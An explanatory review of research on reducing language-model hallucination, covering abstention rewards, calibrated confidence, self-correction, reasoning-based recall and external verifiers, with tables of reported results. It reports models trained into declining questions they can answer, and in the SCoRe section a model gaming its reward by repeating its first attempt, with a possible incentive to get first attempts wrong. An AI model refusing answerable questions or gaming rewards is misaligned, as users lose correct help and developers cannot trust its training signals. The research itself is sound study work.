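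The result changes if the model has some signal of what it knows, such as its activations or the agreement between its answers. Suppose the signal marks half the questions as familiar, and the model gets 75% of its answers to those right but only 7% of its answers to the rest, which is still about 40% overall. The average reward for an answer is now +0.5 on familiar questions and −0.86 on the others. With β = 0.05, the model answers nearly all the familiar questions and declines nearly all the others. The reward function is the same with or without the signal, so what training can achieve depends on how well the model can separate the two groups.

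### Collapse into always declining

Che and colleagues show that a model can also learn to decline questions it is able to answer. They follow the training step by step instead of looking only at where it should end. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their value before training, and m the average reward for answering. Each step changes v in proportion to

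a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the square brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back towards the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As answering becomes rare, the pull that should restore it therefore weakens, as does the push from the reward.

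A model uses the same weights for all questions. When most answers lose points, training lowers a tendency to answer that easy and hard questions share, so the model becomes less likely to answer the easy ones too. If each question had its own separate setting, the model would still end up answering the ones it knows. Che and colleagues list three conditions for collapse: answering everything loses points on average, questions share this tendency, and the model declines in place of answering.

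Learning from groups of samples makes it harder for a model to stop declining. If all eight responses in a group decline, they all score the same, so the group produces no gradient and doesn't change the weights. When a model answers once in a thousand tries, over 99% of its groups are like this. Some developers discard such groups and redraw until they get a mixture. Che and colleagues prove that this gains nothing per sample drawn, because mixed groups become rarer at the same rate.

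A common refinement causes a further problem by dividing each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven responses decline and one is wrong, with a penalty of 9. The wrong answer is 7.875 below the average and the standard deviation is 2.976, so its score is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the gap and the standard deviation are both a ninth as large, so the score is still −2.65. A lone right answer scores +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore teaches the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a threshold of 90%.

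Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and tracking 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering one of these questions fell from nearly 1 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so training had made it decline without removing the knowledge. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

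A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as fast and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end its median probability of answering an easy question was back to 1. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing. They haven't tested refusals that a model words freely. Wei and colleagues saw no collapse, which Che and colleagues attribute to data on which answering probably earned a positive reward on average. That may not be the whole explanation. From memory, both of Wei's models began with more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, yet after training they declined only 45% and 66% of the questions. Collapse looks like a real risk, but nobody has yet established when it happens.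 Developers need to track the answer rate as well as the reward, because the average reward rises from below zero to zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

The threshold can also have too little effect. Terven and colleagues used rewards to train Qwen3-14B to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the answer rate on trivia questions by only 2.0 percentage points. The rate fell by 2.2 points in a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so including the threshold in the reward added no visible control. Terven and colleagues point out that when every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing each reward with the group average cancels the change. Each run used only 504 questions, and their comparisons of different training set-ups were inconclusive.

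### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Another option is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. A program can then withhold the answers below whatever threshold a user needs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on checking weather forecasts.

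A model scores highest on average when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. In general, stating the true probability p scores p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously false answer and stating a confidence of 0%. The logarithmic score has the same problem even with that point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score an average of 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.19, while an obviously false one with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0.

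Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers need facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. The table also gives results on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over ten bands of confidence.

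| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

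On the kind of question it was trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. On other subjects, its stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. If a user asks only for answers with at least 90% confidence on those subjects, many more than one in ten could be wrong.

Calibration is also not enough for choosing which answers to withhold. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer 62% confidence could be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates them, and the trained model scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere. In about seven out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence. A confidence threshold would therefore withhold many right answers and release many wrong ones.

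Che and colleagues recommend training a model to always answer and report its confidence, because this prevents it from collapsing into never answering. They tested this on the mixture that had made their 7-billion-parameter model stop answering. By the end of training, 94% of the model's answers were right and 98% of them were above the threshold. But they read its confidence from its activations with a small classifier, and have not shown that the model could state its confidence equally well in words.

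### Training for accuracy and withholding answers afterwards

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that a model may not need to learn to decline if a program decides which answers to withhold. It first argues that error rate and accuracy do not show which of two models is better at choosing when to decline. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower error rate and the second has the higher accuracy across all questions, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

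They therefore compare methods at equal answer rates. If two methods start from the same model and answer the same number of questions, one can make fewer errors only by giving better answers or by better choosing which answers to withhold. They separate these two effects for TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

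Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have answered 84.3% incorrectly. When a program instead withheld the original model's answers based on their semantic entropy, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. So training made the model no better at identifying its errors than this existing method. TruthRL still made fewer errors because training also improved its answers, correcting a net 5% or so of those it gave.

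That suggested the simple alternative of rewarding the model only for right answers, then fitting a small classifier to its activations and withholding the answers that the classifier rates lowest. The table compares this with three kinds of trained abstention, each at its own answer rate. UCPO is a 2026 method that adjusts the credit for declining during training. The percentages are shares of the answers given, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

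| Trained abstention | Answer rate | Wrong with trained abstention | Wrong with original model and semantic entropy | Wrong with accuracy training and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with a filter, which is strong evidence against them on these questions. The result for TruthRL was much closer. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward for declining, accuracy training followed by selection had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. All of that lead came from a 5-point gap on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie.

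The case for selecting afterwards rests more on control. A developer can move the threshold at any time and get any answer rate from the same model. Retraining TruthRL with rewards for declining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 changed its answer rate by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations. Jha and colleagues saw much larger swings in Granite, and together the two results suggest that the reward is an unreliable way to set the answer rate. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the answer rate dropped abruptly when the reward rose from −1 to −0.9, and further increases had little effect.

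Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often weakened the model's own signs of uncertainty, especially in Llama. A classifier fitted after the training recovered most of that loss, but fitting one requires questions with known answers.

The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues added a classifier to TruthRL to withhold some of the answers the model chose to give. On two of the three question sets, the combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a classifier when the answer rate was low. The classifier can't raise the answer rate, because the model has produced no answers to the questions it declined.

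None of these comparisons tests whether the methods work on new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained each model and classifier on questions from one dataset, then tested it on held-out questions from the same dataset. Developers of a general assistant don't know in advance what people will ask. Terven's trained judge did not generalize well from trivia to other questions, and the confidence estimates that Damani and colleagues trained had seven times the calibration error on new subjects that they had on familiar ones.

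## Can a model find and correct its own errors?

A model that could find and correct its errors would give the reader the right answer instead of only withholding a wrong one. The simplest way to try this is to show the model its own answer and ask it to look for errors, without help from a search engine, a program or a person.

Suppose a share a of the answers are right at first. On review, the model fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Its accuracy afterwards is

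a + (1 − a)f − ab

so reviewing helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. With a = 0.8, f = 0.2 and b = 0.06, the review fixes 4% of all answers and spoils 4.8%, and accuracy falls to 79.2%. It falls even though the model is over three times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, because there are four times as many right answers to spoil.

The condition gets stricter as models improve. At 80% accuracy, f has to be more than 4 times b, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times b. Repeating the review doesn't help either, because if f and b stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards f / (f + b), which is 76.9% here, whatever the starting accuracy.

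### Asking for a second look

Several research groups reported in 2023 that models improved when prompted to criticise their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models of that year. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The table shows accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

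| Model | Arithmetic: first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

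All the models got worse. Each figure except GPT-3.5's comes from only 200 questions, so a drop of two or three points could be chance, but Llama 2's drops were too large for that. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When the prompt asked Llama 2 to verify its answer and explain, instead of asking it to report any serious problems, it scored 58.0% on arithmetic after one review. Asking for problems seems to push a model towards changing its answer, and a multiple-choice question always offers another plausible option.

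Huang and colleagues traced the earlier gains to how researchers had run their tests. Some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so the model never revised a right answer. This sets b to zero, which means revision could not lower the score. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's arithmetic score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. In another case, the first prompt had left out instructions that the review prompt included. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on a writing task, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

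The same paper also compared debate with majority voting, using nine responses for each. Three copies of a model that debated their answers got 83.0% of the arithmetic problems right, while a majority vote among independent responses got 88.2%.

### Checking one claim at a time

A review may work better if the model can't see the answer it is checking. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when it met them in a fresh session. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure on this idea at Meta. It has four steps:

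1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

The third step works best when each question goes into its own prompt, without the draft. If the prompt includes the draft, the model tends to repeat the draft's errors. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with whatever fact a question contained.

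Most of the experiments used Llama 65B, a base model from 2023. On questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right, yet it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The best version of the procedure reduced wrong names per question by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced right names by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38.

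It did better on biographies. The share of claims that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore had about half as many false claims (3.5 instead of 7.3) and only about 5% fewer true ones. The largest improvement came from an extra prompt that asked the model to compare each checking answer with the draft.

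Much of this improvement comes from deletion, which is easier than correction because the model can delete a doubtful name with only some sign that it is wrong, but needs the right name to replace it. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the gains are limited by the information the model already has, and on very rare facts their method did worse than a system that could search the web. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that without outside data the procedure may confirm wrong answers, but doesn't measure how often.

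### Training a model to revise

Training might make f large enough and b small enough if prompting can't. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash competition mathematics problems. They then told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to try again, without saying whether the solution was right.

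They first trained the model on examples. One version used only the model's own revisions that had turned a wrong solution into a right one. Another paired the model's wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problems. The table compares both versions with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they eventually chose.

| Training | First attempt | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Second attempt |
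|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 12.1% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 54.0% |
| Wrong and right solutions in pairs | 52.4% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% |

A model trained only on examples in which the answer changes learns to change its answers, including right ones. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same fixed this, but the model then corrected fewer errors. The examples also contained the original model's mistakes, so as training went on the model became better at fixing those and worse at fixing its own new ones.

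Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on answers it has just written. But a reward for right answers doesn't by itself teach the model to revise, because it can get just as much reward on the training problems by making its first attempt as good as possible and repeating it. The model did this in a trial run.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then gain only by revising. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus:

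bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the second attempt earns 3 points for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for making a right one wrong. Across both attempts, failing and then succeeding earns more than succeeding twice, which might train a model to get its first attempt wrong. There was no sign of this, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Without the bonus, accuracy rose by only 2.6 percentage points on the second attempt, instead of 4.4.

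Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the trained model's rose by 4.4. The more useful comparison is with a model given the same kind of training on single attempts, which got 61.8% right on its first try. The SCoRe model got 64.4% right on its second attempt, but generated about twice as much text. On a programming test, it improved more between attempts, from 52.4% to 64.6%.

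### How checking arises without a reward for it

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their working at length before they answer. Partway through, they often stop, recheck a step and try something else without being prompted. Gwern cited this behaviour against LeCun's claim that errors can only accumulate. Developers can train this behaviour with a reward that depends only on the final answer.

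Training that rewards right answers can teach a model to recheck its work. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and happens to recheck a step in four of them. Three of those four attempts end in the right answer, compared with one of the other four. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.5, so each right attempt scores 0.5 above average and each wrong one 0.5 below. These differences add up to +1 for the attempts with a recheck and −1 for the others. Training makes all the tokens of a successful attempt more likely, including the words that began the recheck, so the model rechecks more often afterward.

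This can work only if the model already rechecks now and then. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that it does. They planted errors in the written reasoning of a range of open models, including some with no training in long reasoning. The models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by continuing with the right value without mentioning it. The researchers conclude that training for reasoning amplifies an existing tendency.

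Writing out intermediate steps can help a model count letters. When DeepSeek-V3 had to say immediately how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it got the number wrong. It had to know how each of the word's tokens is spelled and combine the counts before writing its answer. DeepSeek-R1 first spelled the word out, then checked whether each letter was a D. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI take this as a sign that R1 is the better model for the task, though they assume that the two models learned from similar text.

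R1 avoided an error here rather than correcting one. Extended reasoning also doesn't always help with letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested newer open models on character-level tasks with extended reasoning on and off. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well both ways on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one worked example.

### How often a recheck changes the answer

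In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, and used another model to mark every point where a solution reached a candidate answer. They counted everything between one candidate and the next as a recheck.

Over 90% of the models' rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would be more useful.

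The 2% figure understates how well rechecking works because it is a share of all rechecks, including many that followed a right answer and had nothing to fix. It also leaves out any backtracking before the first candidate answer, such as noticing a slip in the third line of a calculation. Models may make most of their successful corrections at that stage.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the solutions with the most rechecks were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the solutions with the fewest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and better rechecking for 0.3 points. SCoRe's designers had to work against a similar outcome, in which a model improves its first attempt and then doesn't revise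 it.

Later training has at least made the rechecks safe. *REIN* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reflect on a draft and to decline if the draft looks unreliable. Reflection fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). At that starting accuracy, about 77%, it would have broken even if it had spoiled 3.3% of the right drafts, so it was clearly worthwhile. But the net gain was only 60 answers out of 3,201, because reflection fixed so few of the wrong drafts.

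### Mistakes in working and missing facts

A model can check its answer to an arithmetic problem because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. The model can solve it again by another route or test the result directly. When GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is 13 × 745, multiplying the two numbers would have exposed the error. But rereading the answer "June 15" to a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't help a model check it, because neither the question nor the answer contains any information that leads to the correct date.

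Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this into a theorem. They measure what the trained model contains about the right answer with mutual information, I, which is the amount by which seeing the model would reduce an observer's uncertainty about that answer. Whatever the model writes comes from the model and the question, so no amount of writing can contain more information about the answer than the model did. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that

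error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that the model has never seen, I is zero and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. The bound is loose, since the true error rate for a guess is 99.7%. Reasoning for longer, drawing many answers or rechecking each one doesn't change the bound. "I don't know" counts as an error here, so the bound limits how often the model can be right but doesn't mean the model must state a falsehood.

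If models answered factual questions wrongly only because they lacked the facts, extended reasoning would not improve their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by comparing models' accuracy with reasoning off or at its minimum to their accuracy with a modest amount of reasoning.

| Model | Right: off | Right: on | Wrong: off | Wrong: on | Declined: off | Declined: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
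| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 2.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 19.1% | 66.7% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5's accuracy doubled and it gave fewer wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more right, but mainly because it answered more questions. About 30% of its answers were right with reasoning off and 32% with it on. Reasoning's only effect on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was to make it decline more questions.

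### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

GPT-5's result is consistent with the theorem, and it means that many of the facts were already in the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, without extended reasoning. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer plain questions about it in two wordings and in both directions. A model that can say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, would not count as knowing that fact.

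GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without extended reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models built for reasoning, extended reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of those classed as not stored. Some of the recoveries in the second group may have been good guesses, or stored facts that the test had missed.

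The rule about missing facts is therefore too broad, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Sometimes the model has it and can retrieve it with further work. But the facts in this test came from Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to facts from other sources. A model is much less likely to have stored an obscure birthday that appeared in its training text once or never.

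The model may recover these facts without checking anything. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 20.6% with no reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. Most of the gain in a single answer therefore came from the extra computation, regardless of what the words said. The content of the reasoning also helped, particularly over many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered immediately, but the right one after listing the earlier kings. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement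 learning can teach them to do it better.

### When more reasoning makes an error firmer

The benefit levels off quickly. When Zhao and colleagues further increased the amount of reasoning in 14 models, most did not steadily become more accurate on factual questions. o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed while its reasoning grew more than eightfold. The extra reasoning instead changed how often the models attempted an answer. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to an extra 25% of the SimpleQA questions, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors, but 93% of the errors that disappeared had become refusals, not right answers.

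In one reasoning trace, gpt-oss-20b grew more confident in a guess without any new evidence. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, the model began with "maybe in 2005", then mentioned a CV and a list of fellows, neither of which it could consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of a year that was wrong. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort, so most of the longer reasoning came after the guess. Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found for some trivia questions with Qwen3 models of several sizes.

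False facts in a model's reasoning cause some of its wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 reasoning traces for each question. When all the facts in a trace were true, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared traces for the same question. Keeping only traces whose stated facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. They used a model with web search to identify those traces.

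## What does checking by a separate verifier or source add?

A verifier is a model, program or source that judges whether an answer is correct. The web-searching model that Gekhman and colleagues used is one example. Developers can use a verifier to filter or rank a model's drafts before the user sees one, or use its judgments as the reward in training.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

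Someone looking for the prime factors of 9,797 by trying each prime in turn needs 25 divisions to reach 97. Checking the answer, 97 × 101, takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of search required. Anyone with a verifier can produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, but may have to test many. No one knows whether a shortcut always exists, which is the P versus NP question.

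Recognising a name is easier than remembering it, even though recalling a fact involves no search of this kind. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether statements of these facts were true before they could supply the facts. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the original facts declined faster than their ability to judge them.

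GPT-5.4 had the same gap on real facts. It gave the right final score for 50% of a sample of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When it had to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

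Judging an answer still takes some knowledge. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on too little text about a subject could neither supply the facts nor judge them. For example, a model that has never read Kalai's birthday can't recognise it. Models can also judge by outdated facts. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

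*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are acceptable. For example, a model can name someone born in October by picking any famous example, but to check whether a particular local councillor was born in October, it needs that councillor's birthday.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then judged every step of their own work. On most problems, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had got right. This shows only that their checking was better than approving every step, which would have made the two shares equal. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the errors of stronger models are harder to catch. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through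 the rest of a solution, and verifiers then accept it. Weak models often contradict themselves, which verifiers can notice.

### Filtering and redrawing

Suppose a model drafts answers to 1,000 questions and 30% of the drafts are wrong. The table compares two verifiers that each pass 95% of the correct drafts. The first catches 90% of the wrong drafts. The second tends to miss the same errors as the model and catches only 40%.

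| | Catches 90% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 30 | 180 |
| Drafts withheld | 305 | 155 |
| Wrong, of those delivered | 4% | 21% |

In general, if a share w of the drafts is wrong, and the verifier catches a share c of the wrong drafts and passes a share s of the right ones, then

wrong share of delivered answers = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)s]

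The program can ask for another draft when the verifier rejects one, instead of withholding an answer. This works well if the errors are random. If every new draft has a 70% chance of being right, nearly every question gets an accepted answer within eight drafts with the better verifier, and still only 4% of those answers are wrong.

It works badly if the model gets the same 300 questions wrong every time, because the verifier then has up to eight chances to accept a wrong answer to each one. If the verifier catches 90% of wrong drafts, independently, 57% of the 300 questions end with a wrong answer, and about 20% of all delivered answers are wrong.

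A verifier that scores drafts allows best-of-n selection, in which the program draws n drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one. Unlike a majority vote, this can pick a right answer that appears in only one draft. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that with an approximate verifier, selection raises the expected quality of the answer but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much a good verifier could add. It tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the score a perfect verifier could have reached by choosing among their answers. Part of that figure is luck, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by chance.

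### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

On the questions about Colombian law, the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A verifier built on a similar model would probably approve many of those answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models are wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. The most accurate model available may therefore be a verifier that repeats the mistakes of the model it checks.

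Adding judges helps less than you would expect from their number, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). If the judges consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction for a program to detect.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked research and coding work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped on average by only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. But many of these errors came from misreading the requirements. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. Different models can correct one another's misreadings, but catching a falsehood they have all learned requires an outside source.

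### Looking claims up

*EAVer* (2026) describes the usual way to check a long answer as extracting its factual claims, searching for evidence on each, and deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. This takes many searches, which often return the same pages for different claims.

SAFE, a widely used checker, uses only the short snippets that a search engine returns. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a checker that opens the full pages, including PDFs. For each claim, a model writes search queries for up to five rounds and chooses pages to read in full. The checker then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text and checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, its judgments matched theirs 97% of the time on the source and 88% on the content, compared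 with 94% and 82% for SAFE.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model under test has to cite its sources, and another model asks two follow-up questions. The figures below are the share of claims that fail either part of the check, except in programming, where they are the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or similar error.

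| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking, though two of the eight figures rose slightly. The rates overstate how many falsehoods the models wrote, because a true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a failure. Search does far better on short questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the highest score that errors in the test allow.

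### Real pages that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail in both ways.

| Model | Wrong source | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

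With search, the models rarely cited a paper that didn't exist, but they often cited a real paper for a claim it didn't support. One answer correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

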